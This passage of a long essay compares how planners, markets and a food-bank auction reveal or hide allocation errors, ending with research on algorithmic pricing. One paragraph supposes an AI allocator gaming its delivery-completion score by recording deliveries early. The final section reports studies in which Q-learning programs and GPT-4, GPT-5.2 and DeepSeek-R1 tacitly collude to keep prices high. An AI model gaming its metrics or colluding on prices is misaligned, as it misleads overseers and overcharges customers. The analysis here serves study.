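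Unsold stocks were evidence of the opposite mistake. An inspector could count unwanted shoes in a warehouse, but the factory had already met its quota by making them. Prices outside the official system were more informative. Farm households could legally sell food from their own plots in collective-farm markets, where prices responded to demand. Factories also employed expediters to find scarce materials, often through deals that broke the rules. A planner who saw an illegal price twice the official one could have inferred that somebody badly needed the material, though the price would also have included a premium for the risk of arrest. The people who knew these prices had good reason to hide them from the planner.

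Complaints did reach Moscow. In the late 1950s the party's control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year from party members and investigated about 1,000 of them. Hardly any of these investigations concerned false output reports. Harrison found only 101 such cases in the files for 1943 to 1962, including 13 that the investigators rejected. Whistle-blowers often worked under the people they accused. Nicholas Lampert, whose research Harrison summarises, found that they commonly suffered reprisals and that the authorities failed to protect them.

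The investigators did not always act on what they found either. Four out of five party cases ended in reassignment or a milder penalty, and investigators considered prosecution in only about one in seven. When false reports of farm deliveries multiplied at the end of the 1950s, the commission had the warnings on file. In 1961 it apologised for not putting them together or telling the party's central committee.

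Defects in Cheliabinsk's housing were harder to hide, because people had to live with them. In the last days of 1960, city leaders accepted 36 unfinished apartment blocks as complete. The blocks lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. Residents protested and newspapers criticised the city, but the provincial party defended the officials responsible. They had already shared a bonus of a million rubles for the previous year's construction.

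The residents' evidence was much better than the city's figures, and they needed no one's permission to collect it. An overseer of an AI allocator could learn a lot from people in their position. But in Cheliabinsk, the only bodies that could discipline the city's leaders belonged to the leaders' own party, which those leaders had helped to report success.

### Grain deliveries in China

China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. The central government blamed bad weather and local leaders who had exaggerated their harvests. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, find that much of the harm came from how the state collected grain. It decided in advance how much each region must hand over and did not reduce the amount when the harvest failed.

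The study's data cover 19 of China's 24 provinces, which had 77% of the population. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, enough grain remained in rural areas to give each person 2,329 calories a day. Allowing for the number of children and old people, the study estimates that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to survive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. Even if these figures are some way off, there was enough food on average, so many people could have starved only if some places had far less than others.

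During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per head, a pattern that did not appear in other years. Officials had exaggerated harvests at the time, so Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, land and rural population instead. They also used the 1990 census to count the survivors born around the famine years in each county, and found fewer in counties with better conditions for growing grain.

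Planners set delivery targets from harvests usually two or more years old, because checking a harvest took that long. They aimed to leave farmers enough to live on and take the rest, so fertile regions had to hand over a larger share. Meng and colleagues explain the result with an example in which two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The planner expects a poor harvest one year in five and fixes deliveries so that all three will have the same amount on average. The figures below are in tons, with small rounding differences.

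| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The poor harvest comes to 336 tons, enough to give everyone 112. But region A, with the best land, ends up with 94 tons and goes hungry. Its harvest has fallen by 50 tons and region B's by only 34, yet each must still deliver as much as before.

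To see whether this happened in practice, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest planners would have expected in each province from 1954 to 1964 by projecting the harvest of two years earlier forward at the province's recent growth rate. Deaths generally rose as the actual harvest fell further short of this estimate. With no shortfall anywhere, their model predicts about 10.3 deaths per thousand people, close to the average of 10.7 in the three years before the famine. They attribute between 32% and 43% of the famine's deaths to the fixed and uneven deliveries, depending on whether they account for differences in political zeal and differences between years.

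They call this a rough calculation, and it relies on delivery targets they reconstructed. By this estimate, other causes account for more than half of the deaths. Another study they cite attributes about 16% to political radicalism, which led some provinces to deliver more grain.

### False reports and fixed deliveries

Exaggerated harvest reports and inflexible deliveries made each other worse, but they need different remedies. If local leaders had overstated the 1957 harvest, planners would have set the 1959 delivery too high. But an honest report of the 1959 harvest would not have saved anybody in region A unless someone had then reduced its delivery of 106 tons.

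Fixed deliveries also had a purpose. Local leaders often understated their harvests to please the farmers, keep some grain or hold down future targets. If the state had cut deliveries whenever a region reported a bad year, more regions would have reported one. Planners who acted on the reports would encourage lies, but if they ignored them, they couldn't respond to a real disaster. Satellites make this choice much easier because they can estimate a harvest without relying on the people who grew it.

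Villagers could see that there was too little food. Communal kitchens that had served large meals suddenly ran out, and people ate unripe crops from the fields. But the government had banned private grain stores and private trade, so no market price could rise in a hungry county and nobody could legally bring grain there to sell. It also stopped people from leaving their villages. Markets do not rule out famine either. Amartya Sen found that in the Bengal famine of 1943, many rural labourers could not afford food from districts that had a surplus.

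Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister, raised the danger of famine at a leadership meeting in Lushan in July 1959, months before that year's grain collection. Many leaders did not believe production had fallen, or blamed any trouble on a failure to enforce collective farming. Years of under-reporting made it easy to suspect that a village that said it was hungry was hiding grain. The government did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, when many of the victims were already dead, and did not send large quantities of grain to the countryside until 1961.

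### Glushkov's network

Soviet scientists thought computers could give planners faster and better information. Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and handle economic data in peacetime. Gerovitch writes in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military did not want to share its facilities.

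Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist, had a more ambitious plan, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. On 1 October 1970 he asked the Politburo to pay for it. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes a system that would still have relied on state plans but used computer models to predict when supply and demand would balance. Glushkov also considered electronic money. Its designers planned about 200 regional computer centres, 2,500 centres for branches of industry and 22,000 others.

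A party congress approved the idea of the national network in 1971, but nobody built it. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames rivalry between institutions rather than backward technology, since the Soviet military had working networks. The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning committee, had already competed for control of an earlier version of the project. e-flux quotes Peters as saying that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists," in a comparison with the American network that grew into the internet.

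The CIA study gives more weight to equipment. It reports that the hardware for the earlier network did not exist in the mid-1960s, and that the most common civilian mainframes still broke down about once a week two decades later. These accounts are compatible, since a state could equip its army well and its factories badly. But the study concludes that incentives held back factory computing more than equipment did.

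By the end of 1985, only 8.4% of Soviet industrial enterprises had computerised management systems, although about a third of those with more than 500 employees did. Many directors preferred not to have one. A director who wanted to exaggerate his need for steel could do so fairly easily on paper. On a computer, he might have to enter a false figure for the steel in each product, which would contradict figures elsewhere in the database. If he changed only the final total, an inspector could easily spot it, and he could no longer claim to have made a mistake in his sums.

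Directors who did use computers properly gained little from it. A television factory in Lviv had a system that could track production by the minute, but planners scheduled its supplies only to within three or four months, so workers lost almost as much time as before. The ministry kept cutting a Barnaul radio factory's requests for materials even when accurate computer reports supported them. Some ministries insisted on plans that computer calculations had already proved impossible.

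OGAS would have moved reports of this kind faster. Its designers wanted to help planners, and it could have helped the central authorities catch directors who contradicted themselves. Shoppers in Cheliabinsk or farmers in Riazan would have gained nothing from it unless they could also see the data.

### Alarms in Chilean factories

Salvador Allende's government in Chile also wanted to manage nationalised industry by computer, but Allende intended to bring about socialism while keeping elections, a free press and the rule of law, as The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn* explains. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer. Beer specialised in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves.

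The project they began became known as Cybersyn. Miller Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes how Beer and a Chilean team modelled the nationalised factories and built a network that carried economic data quickly between the factory floor and the government. It was meant to work like this:

1. Engineers drew a flow chart of each factory and chose a few indicators to track, such as raw materials, output and the share of workers absent.
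2. The factory sent its figures regularly to Santiago by telex, a machine that transmits typed messages.
3. A computer program compared each new figure with earlier ones. It estimated whether a change was a passing blip, a sudden jump or the start of a trend.
4. If the change looked important, the factory's own managers received the first alert and had a set time to deal with it.
5. If they had not solved the problem by then, the alert went to the committee for their sector. It could go on to the committee for their whole branch of industry and finally to the state development corporation.

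Beer wanted this delay to keep the government from interfering in every factory every day. Managers could fix a broken loom without a minister hearing about it, but if the figures were true, they could not hide a serious problem for long.

The figures were ratios between three amounts that Beer called actuality, capability and potentiality. Suppose a mill spins 60 tons of cotton a week (actuality), could spin 80 with its present machines and staff (capability), and could spin 100 with new investment (potentiality). Beer defined productivity as actuality divided by capability, 60/80 = 0.75. Latency is capability divided by potentiality, 80/100 = 0.8. Multiplying the two gives the mill's overall performance, 0.6.

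A Soviet director would have seen at once that he could raise his productivity ratio to 0.92, without producing any more cotton, by persuading the engineers that the mill was capable of only 65 tons. The program looked for changes, so it could not have caught him as long as the false figure stayed the same every week. It would also have missed a mill that had always wasted a third of its cotton, or one that steadily produced cloth that nobody wanted. Cybersyn's alarms could have caught sudden failures such as a broken machine or a missed delivery, but the government would still have needed customers, workers or inspectors to point out long-standing mistakes.

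### Beer's meters and the October strike

Beer also wanted ordinary people to be able to signal the government. He proposed a simple meter with a dial that people could turn to show how satisfied they were while watching a political broadcast. The system would add up the settings and show the total to both the politicians and the viewers. He called such signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. His team made prototypes, but the government never introduced the meters.

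The meters would have had a great advantage over the factory figures because the people affected by a policy would have set them. Nobody would have had to predict what might go wrong or choose an indicator for it. Viewers would also have seen the result, so a minister could not have quietly ignored it.

However, a single total would have hidden disagreement. If 70 people set their dials to 9 out of 10 and 30 set theirs to 1, the average is 6.6, which is the same as if all 100 were mildly content. A low reading also wouldn't have shown whether people disliked the bread ration or the speaker. The government would have decided who received a meter and which broadcasts they could react to. Without anonymity, people might have been afraid to turn the dial down.

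The telex network proved useful in October 1972 during a truck owners' strike, an emergency its designers had not planned for. Many shopkeepers and professionals joined the strike. Government staff used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where goods were running short, then directed the trucks that were still working. People read the messages and made the decisions, so the strike tested fast communication but not the statistical alarms.

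It also showed that better information can strengthen a government against people who refuse to cooperate with it. The strikers were trying to pressure an elected government, and many Chileans were glad it could keep food moving. A dictatorship could use the same machines to outlast a strike by people with no other way to be heard.

Cybersyn was never fully operational, according to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). The team built a prototype control room in Santiago, but the government never ran the economy from it. A computer model for testing economic policies remained experimental. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so nobody knows whether factories would have learned to manipulate their indicators, or whether ministers would have respected the delay before an alert reached them.

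### Replacing reports with sensors

AI systems with good sensors could have prevented many of the Soviet frauds. A camera at the gate of factory no. 255 would have counted the tanks that left. If every crate of butter had carried its own code, a computer would have flagged any butter the state bought twice. Sensors would also have found the steel a director had hidden. Planners would then have needed to allow some official reserves, or the next late delivery would have stopped the factory.

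Some things would still go unmeasured. A system that counts finished apartment blocks may include 36 roofless ones in Cheliabinsk unless someone has thought to make it check for roofs. That check is easy to add afterwards, but the residents noticed the missing roofs without being told what to look for.

Although an AI allocator has no salary or career to protect, its developers might train it, or its owners might judge it, by the share of deliveries it records as complete. It could then improve its score as Soviet directors did, by accepting poor goods or recording deliveries too early. It could do this without deliberate dishonesty, for example if it learned to close an order when the truck left the depot instead of when the customer unpacked the goods.

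Who controls the sensors matters even more. The potato fraud in Ovruch required the cooperation of farms, party officials, government officials and the head of the procurement office, any of whom could have revealed it. If a single AI allocator collected the data from the farm, the warehouse and the shop, one error or deliberate change could make all three records wrong in the same way. Its operators could also switch off a camera or withhold the footage. An overseer would be better able to detect such problems if the farm and the shop kept their own records, or if somebody else owned some of the cameras.

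Even with excellent sensors, Peng Dehuai would not have had the authority to reduce grain deliveries. A satellite could have confirmed in the autumn of 1959 that the harvest had fallen, but Mao had already dismissed Peng by then.

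## What food banks revealed once they could bid

The Soviet and Chinese records show how planners went wrong, but not what they would have learned if factories and villages had been able to bid for supplies. Feeding America, a US charity, made roughly that change. It collects surplus food from manufacturers and distributors for about 210 regional food banks, most of which pass it on to local pantries and soup kitchens. Its headquarters used to choose which food bank to offer each truckload. Since July 2005, food banks have bid for the loads in a currency that exists only for this purpose.

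### The queue

Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the new system and later studied its results. Prendergast's *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) describes the old system as a queue. Headquarters estimated each food bank's need with a "Goal Factor", which depended mainly on how many poor people lived in its area. The food bank that had received the least food relative to its need went to the front. Staff offered it a truckload, which it had four to six hours to accept, and it had to pay for transport. If it declined, staff tried the next food bank.

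Headquarters wanted to provide the same number of pounds of food for every client, and it came very close. A food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food. An auditor who checked the queue against that target would have found almost nothing wrong.

But the target treated a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter. It also ignored the three-quarters of food banks' supplies that came from other sources, such as local grocers and manufacturers. Headquarters knew little about that food, and offered the Idaho food bank potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them.

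Headquarters could have learned of such mistakes from refusals, but its rules discouraged food banks from refusing loads. Donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly, so a food bank that refused a load lost its place in the queue just as if it had accepted. Fresh produce was an exception, according to *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016), a draft of a later article.

Food banks also passed unwanted food to one another. An earlier draft, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015), puts this at 86 million pounds, compared with the 200 to 250 million pounds that headquarters allocated each year. Some of the shared food probably came from local donors, but the amount suggests a lot of food was going to the wrong place first. Directors mostly shared with colleagues they knew well, so a food bank could miss out if its director knew few of the others.

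Staff suspected that some food banks had much better local supplies than others, but they had no data to justify treating food banks differently. They usually kept to the formula to avoid any appearance of favouritism.

### Bidding with shares

A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and Chicago academics spent more than a year designing a replacement. One director, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but he later became one of the auction's most enthusiastic users.

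The committee feared that selling the food for money would favour food banks that were good at fundraising, which those in the poorest areas might not be. It therefore created "shares", which food banks can spend only on loads in the auction. The Goal Factor still determines each food bank's budget. Each one began with shares in proportion to its need, and every midnight headquarters redistributes the shares spent that day in the same proportion. If food banks spend 10,000 shares on Monday, one with 2% of the total need receives 200 of them that night, whatever it bought.

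Unspent shares keep their value, so a food bank that sees nothing it wants can wait. If the supply of food grows by 5% over a year, headquarters issues 5% more shares. This is meant to keep prices steady, so that food banks can use past prices to decide how much to bid.

Auctions close at noon and 4 pm on weekdays. Bids are secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Secrecy protects small food banks, whose few employees have no time to watch for last-minute bids. Small food banks can also bid together to share a truckload, or ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them. Food banks with below-median need can borrow shares without interest to buy a popular load, and must use at least half the shares they receive each night to repay the loan. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used credit.

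Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares. Suppose two food banks bid −500 and −1,200 for a truckload of fizzy drinks that nobody much wants. The first bid is higher, so that food bank gets the drinks and receives 500 shares. Under the queue, staff had to pressure food banks into taking such loads. Food banks can also auction their own food and keep most of the shares it earns.

Food banks can check the result of an auction. If a food bank bids 5,000 shares and then learns that the load went for 4,000, it knows that something is wrong. Food banks can make this check even though the winning bids are not quite market prices, since the bidders are dividing up donated food and cannot spend their shares on anything else. The bids are also not accounting prices, because headquarters does not choose them, or strictly supporting prices, because a food bank that expects little competition may bid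 less than a load is worth to it.

### What the bids showed

At average prices from 2005 to 2011, a food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Prendergast's 2016 draft also gives an estimate of 143 pounds, from a statistical model that accounts for differences between years and food banks but excludes negative prices. The ratio depends on the method, but under the earlier queue system, a pound of produce counted the same as a pound of cereal.

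Many food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors and had little use for more, so these ratios do not mean that they thought produce was worthless. Prendergast also gives the example of a Tennessee food bank that needs produce and sees a load nearby. Other food banks don't bid because they know that a load closer to them will soon appear, so the Tennessee food bank can win with a very low bid even if it values the produce highly.

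Headquarters also limited what the prices could show by not allowing negative bids for produce. In 2008, about 26% of produce sold for zero. That price could not show whether food banks were almost willing to pay for a load or would have needed a large reward to take it.

The bids showed which food banks had good local supplies, which the committee had been unable to measure. Members had considered judging this by whether large food companies were nearby, but directors kept pointing out exceptions. Once bidding began, some food banks spent their shares on scarce foods such as cereal and pasta, while others bought large amounts of cheaper food. Prendergast calls the first group "food rich" and the second "food poor", and compares their average purchases with what they would have received under the queue.

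| Pounds per food bank per year | Cheaper foods | More expensive foods |
|---|---|---|
| Under the queue | 1,910,000 | 573,000 |
| Food rich, when bidding | 1,150,000 | 685,000 |
| Food poor, when bidding | 2,300,000 | 514,000 |

Prendergast sorted the food banks by what they bought, so some difference between the groups was inevitable. The figures also depend on the assumption that both groups saved the same proportion of their shares, but the food rich left more unspent, which lowered prices for everybody else. After allowing for this, he found that the food poor received 66% more of the cheaper foods than under the queue and 10% more of the expensive ones.

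Headquarters could not have achieved the same result by adjusting its formula to send better food to larger food banks. In the 2016 draft, the Goal Factor accounts for only about a third of the lasting differences in the quality of food that food banks chose. Their choices also varied widely from one two-month period to the next, as local donations changed.

Bids can also reveal a sudden shortage. Daryle Bascom, who runs operations at a Missouri food bank, wanted a truckload of baby formula during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) reports that he won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a New York food bank for 40,000, more than Bascom had in his account. Anyone who saw the two prices could tell that formula was scarce, but not whether New York's babies needed it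 more than Missouri's, because the New York food bank might have had more shares to spend.

### How much the auction helped

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that reallocating the food raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million a year by getting food from closer to home, and donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Large food banks had chosen fewer pounds of more expensive food, so the 72% difference doesn't measure how much better off the small food banks' clients were.

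In the 2016 draft, Prendergast compared the two systems using yearly totals from 1999 to 2011 and records of 64,570 auctions from 2005 onwards. Under the queue, a food bank with 10% more need received about 10% more food. Under the auction it received only 4.3% more, because larger food banks bought more expensive food or left shares unspent. Prendergast had no Goal Factors from before 2006, so he used later ones for the earlier years. This should not matter much because Goal Factors change slowly.

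To put a value on the change, the draft further assumes that a food bank's loss grows with the square of the distance between the food it has and the food it wants. It estimates a gain of 1.5% to 5.5% of the greatest value that all the food in the system could have had. That total includes food that headquarters never handled, so these percentages cannot be compared directly with the published 21%.

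In *Choice by Design*, Sam Altmann, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, studies 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017, including the losing bids. He has no records of what food banks had in their warehouses, so he infers it from their bids. After winning a load, a food bank is 35% less likely to bid for the same type of food, and then gradually returns to its usual rate. If that takes a long time, the food bank probably has another supplier.

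Altmann uses these estimates to simulate how the same food banks would have fared under the queue. He finds that the auction is as good for them as a 32.7% increase in the amount of food, and that 87.9% of them are better off. Food banks are about three times as willing to accept a load in the simulated queue as in the auction. They are more willing because they don't know when the next offer will come, but headquarters could easily have mistaken their willingness for satisfaction.

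An earlier version of the paper, Altmann's *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*, estimated the gain at 17.1%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how he models the food banks, though the auction does better in both versions.

Prendergast compares the years before and after food banks began bidding, so anything else that changed in that time could affect his results. Altmann avoids this problem by simulating both systems under the same conditions, but his results depend on how accurate his model of the food banks is. He also measures the value of food by what the food banks bid, so he would not notice if a director misjudged what clients wanted.

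Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to bids that show how strongly each food bank wants a load. Another 48% comes from offering many loads at once, so that food banks can compare them. An AI allocator could also wait for a day's donations and allocate them together, which might achieve some of this gain without an auction if it knew what the food banks wanted.

### A weak opponent

The queue was a simple rule that ignored most of what an AI allocator could find out. A modern system could read warehouse records, track refrigerator space and forecast local donations, and would probably have noticed Idaho's potatoes. Prendergast thinks that offering everyone the same mix was close to the best headquarters could do with the information it had. Levitt (2026), in *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They're Needed Most*, reports that researchers helped Feeding America send more donations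 to smaller food banks and reduce waste by redesigning a matching algorithm.

However, if an allocator collected more data and used it to send more food to warehouses with empty shelves, food banks would again have a reason to under-report their stocks. In the auction, they can ask for more cereal, but they have to give up shares to get it.

The auction also relies on the Goal Factor being right. If a factory closes and the formula is slow to reflect the new poverty, the local food bank will have too few shares, and its low bids will look like those of a food bank that needs little. The designers set up a committee to hear appeals in such cases, but no food bank had appealed when Prendergast wrote in 2017. He takes this as a sign that small food banks were content. That interpretation fits the other evidence, but without any appeals, nobody had found out whether one would work.

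Food banks use the auction to divide up food that already exists, and nobody uses shares to decide what to grow or which factory to build, so the auction does not answer Mises's objection about machines and raw materials. It also works partly because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day. A losing bidder can try again the next day, whereas a hospital that needs a ventilator tonight cannot wait.

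Feeding America also revised the Goal Factor and brought some additional organisations into the system in 2005. Donations rose quickly. In the first seven months, food banks obtained 192 million pounds through the auction, including about 12 million pounds that food banks had put up for auction themselves, compared with about 140 million over the same months of a normal year. The timing suggests that the auction helped, but Hurricane Katrina struck during those months and may also have prompted people to give. Prendergast acknowledged in 2015 that the increase had many possible causes.

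Altmann reports that in about 2015, Feeding America stopped auctioning fresh produce and began sending it directly to one or two urban food banks that had been taking nearly all of it. Years of bids had shown which food banks wanted the produce, but once it left the auction, Feeding America could no longer tell from bids whether another food bank had begun to need it. This is a small-scale version of the problem Pirrong sees in AI planning.

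### A simulation that favoured the planner

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, by Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero, describes a simulation in which the planner easily beat the market. Each simulated economy has 150 industries. The planner receives an imperfect estimate of demand, works out how much every industry should produce and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms adjust their output over ten rounds as prices respond to shortages.

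A scoring program then measures 11 kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and environmental damage, and combines them into a loss score, where lower is better, using 25 sets of weights. Across ten simulated economies, the planner's mean loss was 0.1018 and the market's was 0.3072. Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better, because the simulation gave the planner several advantages.

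Only the planner uses the production matrix, a table of what each industry needs from the others. Suppose power stations use 20% of the electricity they generate, and households want 80 units. The planner solves x = 0.2x + 80 and finds that the stations must generate 100. Firms in the simulated market never buy inputs, which makes production easier for them but leaves them unable to respond when one industry holds up another. The scoring program compares total output with what households want, so power stations that generated 80 units would get full marks, although only 64 would reach households.

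The simulation also assigns firms to industries at random, and no new firms can enter. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 industries (40.7%) had no firms. Some goods still arrived from informal suppliers and a built-in reserve, but no entrepreneur could respond to a shortage of shoes by opening a shoe factory. The planner avoids this problem because it sets a production target for every industry.

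Violations of people's rights count towards the score, but the program fixes the planner's violations at zero, so a planner that relied on forced labour would score the same as one that did not. Fernández Salguero ran another 100 simulated economies and the planner won in all of them, but every simulation gave the planner the same advantages.

The simulation cannot show whether people would notice a planner's mistakes. The scoring program reads the true demand for every good directly, so nobody in the simulated economy has to discover, for example, that there are too few shoes.

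### What a fair test would need

Fernández Salguero proposes a redesign in which planners and firms face the same production constraints, and each sees only what someone in its position could know. Firms could enter new industries, and an independent team would design some of the test economies after both sides had fixed their rules. These changes would allow a fairer comparison of how well each side allocates resources. Testing oversight would also require people who do not already know the right answer.

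A test with real food banks could randomly divide them into separate networks with similar needs and the same mix of donated food. Some networks would use the auction, and an AI allocator would assign food in the others. Randomising individual food banks within one network would work less well, because removing some bidders from the auction would change the prices for the rest.

The AI allocator should have the warehouse records and written requests that a capable system would use in practice. It could also start with past bids, but the test would have to run long enough for those bids to go out of date. Independent staff would measure how much food spoiled, how many people each pantry turned away and what transport cost. Neither the bids nor the allocator's own predictions could serve as the main measure of success, because each would favour the system that produced it.

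To measure oversight, the testers could plant errors at random times, such as recording a full refrigerator as empty or deleting one food bank's requests. Directors and auditors would see only the information each system normally provides and would have the same number of hours to check each one. The testers would measure how long after each error began someone outside the allocator correctly identified it, and how long after it began the allocation changed. They would need to include errors that nobody found, since leaving them out would make the worse system look faster.

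Suppose an error sends one 25,000-pound truckload a day to the wrong food bank. If directors using the auction find the error after 6 days and those supplied by the AI allocator take 20, the extra delay misdirects another 350,000 pounds. The testers would also need to count false alarms, because an auditor who reported every delivery as a mistake would find all the real ones immediately. To limit the harm, the testers could replace misdirected food or try the errors first in a simulation based on old auction records.

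The testers should plant some errors that the auction is likely to hide. If they halved the recorded number of poor people in one area, the food bank there would receive too few shares, and its bids would fall as though its clients needed less food. A count of the people its pantries turned away might reveal the mistake sooner than prices would.

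## When prices exist but stop reporting what people want

A food bank with too few shares bids as though its clients needed little, and people with little money affect market prices in the same way. Suppose a pharmacy has one course of a medicine left. Rosa will probably lose her sight without it, but she can raise at most $300. Henry would pay $2,000 to treat a rash that would clear up by itself in a month. At any price between $300 and $2,000, Henry gets the medicine.

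Every price in that range is a supporting price in Nisan and Segal's sense, so it proves that the allocation is efficient. An overseer who learns that the medicine sold for $1,500 knows somebody was willing to pay that much. The price does not show how much good the medicine did or whether Rosa wanted it.

A high price can help Rosa later if it leads manufacturers to make more and the price then falls below $300. But if the price stays at $1,500, the pharmacy may have full shelves and no queue while people like Rosa go without. Feeding America avoided much of this problem by giving out shares according to need. Cash benefits do something similar in an ordinary market by letting poorer people's wants affect prices.

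### Costs that prices leave out or add together

Prices also leave out harm to people who take no part in the deal, which economists call an externality. A tin mine that poisons a river can undercut a cleaner rival because it saves the cost of treating its waste. The price of tin then falls, just as it would if somebody had found a richer seam, but an overseer would be wrong to take this as good news.

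Otto Neurath, who wanted an economy without money, had a more basic objection. Mises thought planners needed a common unit to decide whether a railway was worth building, but Neurath denied that any single unit could settle such questions. One of his examples was whether to save coal or spare people hard work. The answer depends partly on how much power people expect to get from water and sunlight, and partly on how much they care about later generations who might freeze if the coal ran out.

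Mises could reasonably have replied that somebody has to choose, and that every choice implies some rate of exchange between coal and human effort. But people disagree about that rate. If two energy plans each cost $100 million, and one burns more coal while the other sends more people underground, an overseer who sees only the totals has no reason to prefer either. To dispute the choice, she needs to know how many tons of coal and hours of work each plan requires.

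### Information that somebody has to pay for

Prices only partly reflect even the facts that do affect them. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Suppose that finding out whether a mining company has struck good ore takes expensive research. If the share price revealed everything the research could uncover, nobody would pay for the research. But if nobody did the research, the price would reveal nothing about the ore, and a trader could profit by paying for it. The market therefore cannot settle in either state.

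The market can settle if the price also moves for reasons unrelated to what research reveals, such as a change in how many shares are for sale. Traders who haven't done the research then can't tell whether good news or a shortage of sellers caused a high price. Those who have done it can tell, and can earn enough from that knowledge to cover the cost of their research.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, this is the share of the variation in the informed traders' information that the price fails to reveal:

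(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here c is the cost of the research and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. The quality of the research, n, is the variance of the part of the return that research can predict divided by the variance of the part nobody can predict. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, about 11% remains hidden. Doubling the cost of research raises this to about 22%. Extra noise doesn't change the result, because it makes research more profitable and enough additional traders do research to cancel it out.

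AI could therefore make market prices more informative. If software cut the cost of research to a tenth, only about 1% would remain hidden in this example. But this applies only to facts that traders can profit from knowing, and nobody makes money by finding out that Rosa is going blind. An overseer who relies on the price is also in the same position as a trader who has done no research. People watching tin in January 2026 had this problem and had to look at warehouses and trading data to resolve it.

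### Sellers that stop competing

The traders in that model compete, but sellers do not always compete. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, for example, might each earn $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a competitive one. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,500 a day until the rival responds. If the rival matches the cut the next day and stays low, the first station gains $500 once and loses $400 every day afterwards. Both owners therefore do better by leaving the price high, provided each expects the other to respond and cares enough about future profits. They can do this without speaking to each other, and competition law usually targets explicit agreements.

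Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table that scores each price in each situation, defined by recent prices. After every round, the program moves the score for the price it just charged towards that round's profit plus the estimated value of the situation that followed, discounted because it lies in the future. A price cut that sets off a price war therefore ends up with a low score, even if it was profitable in the round when it was made.

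The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They usually settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues treat this punishment as essential evidence of collusion, because high prices alone might mean only that the programs had failed to learn what was most profitable. Substantial collusion continued with three or four sellers, though it weakened as the number of sellers rose.

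These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which made it doubtful that real shops would use them. Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in runs of 300 rounds. In each round, each model received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 previous rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. It was told what each unit cost to make, but not how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

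The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, while another mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales. In this market each unit costs 1 to make, competing firms would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.92. Across 21 runs with each version, prices were generally above the competitive level. They averaged 1.69 with the second version and were higher with the first. In February 2026 the researchers tried the first version on GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and its prices averaged 1.79.

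The models' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues returned runs to an earlier round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, whereas sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed prices, although economic theory predicts that impatient sellers will find it harder to collude.

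A shopkeeper using such a model might not know this was happening. ChatGPT answered no when asked whether it would lead a user into collusion. Fish and colleagues point out that several merchants could all act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

### How easily the high prices break down

Real competitors differ more than two copies of GPT-4 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using versions of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They made some sellers patient and others short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to look.

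| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two patient models, one much smaller than the other | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two models, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

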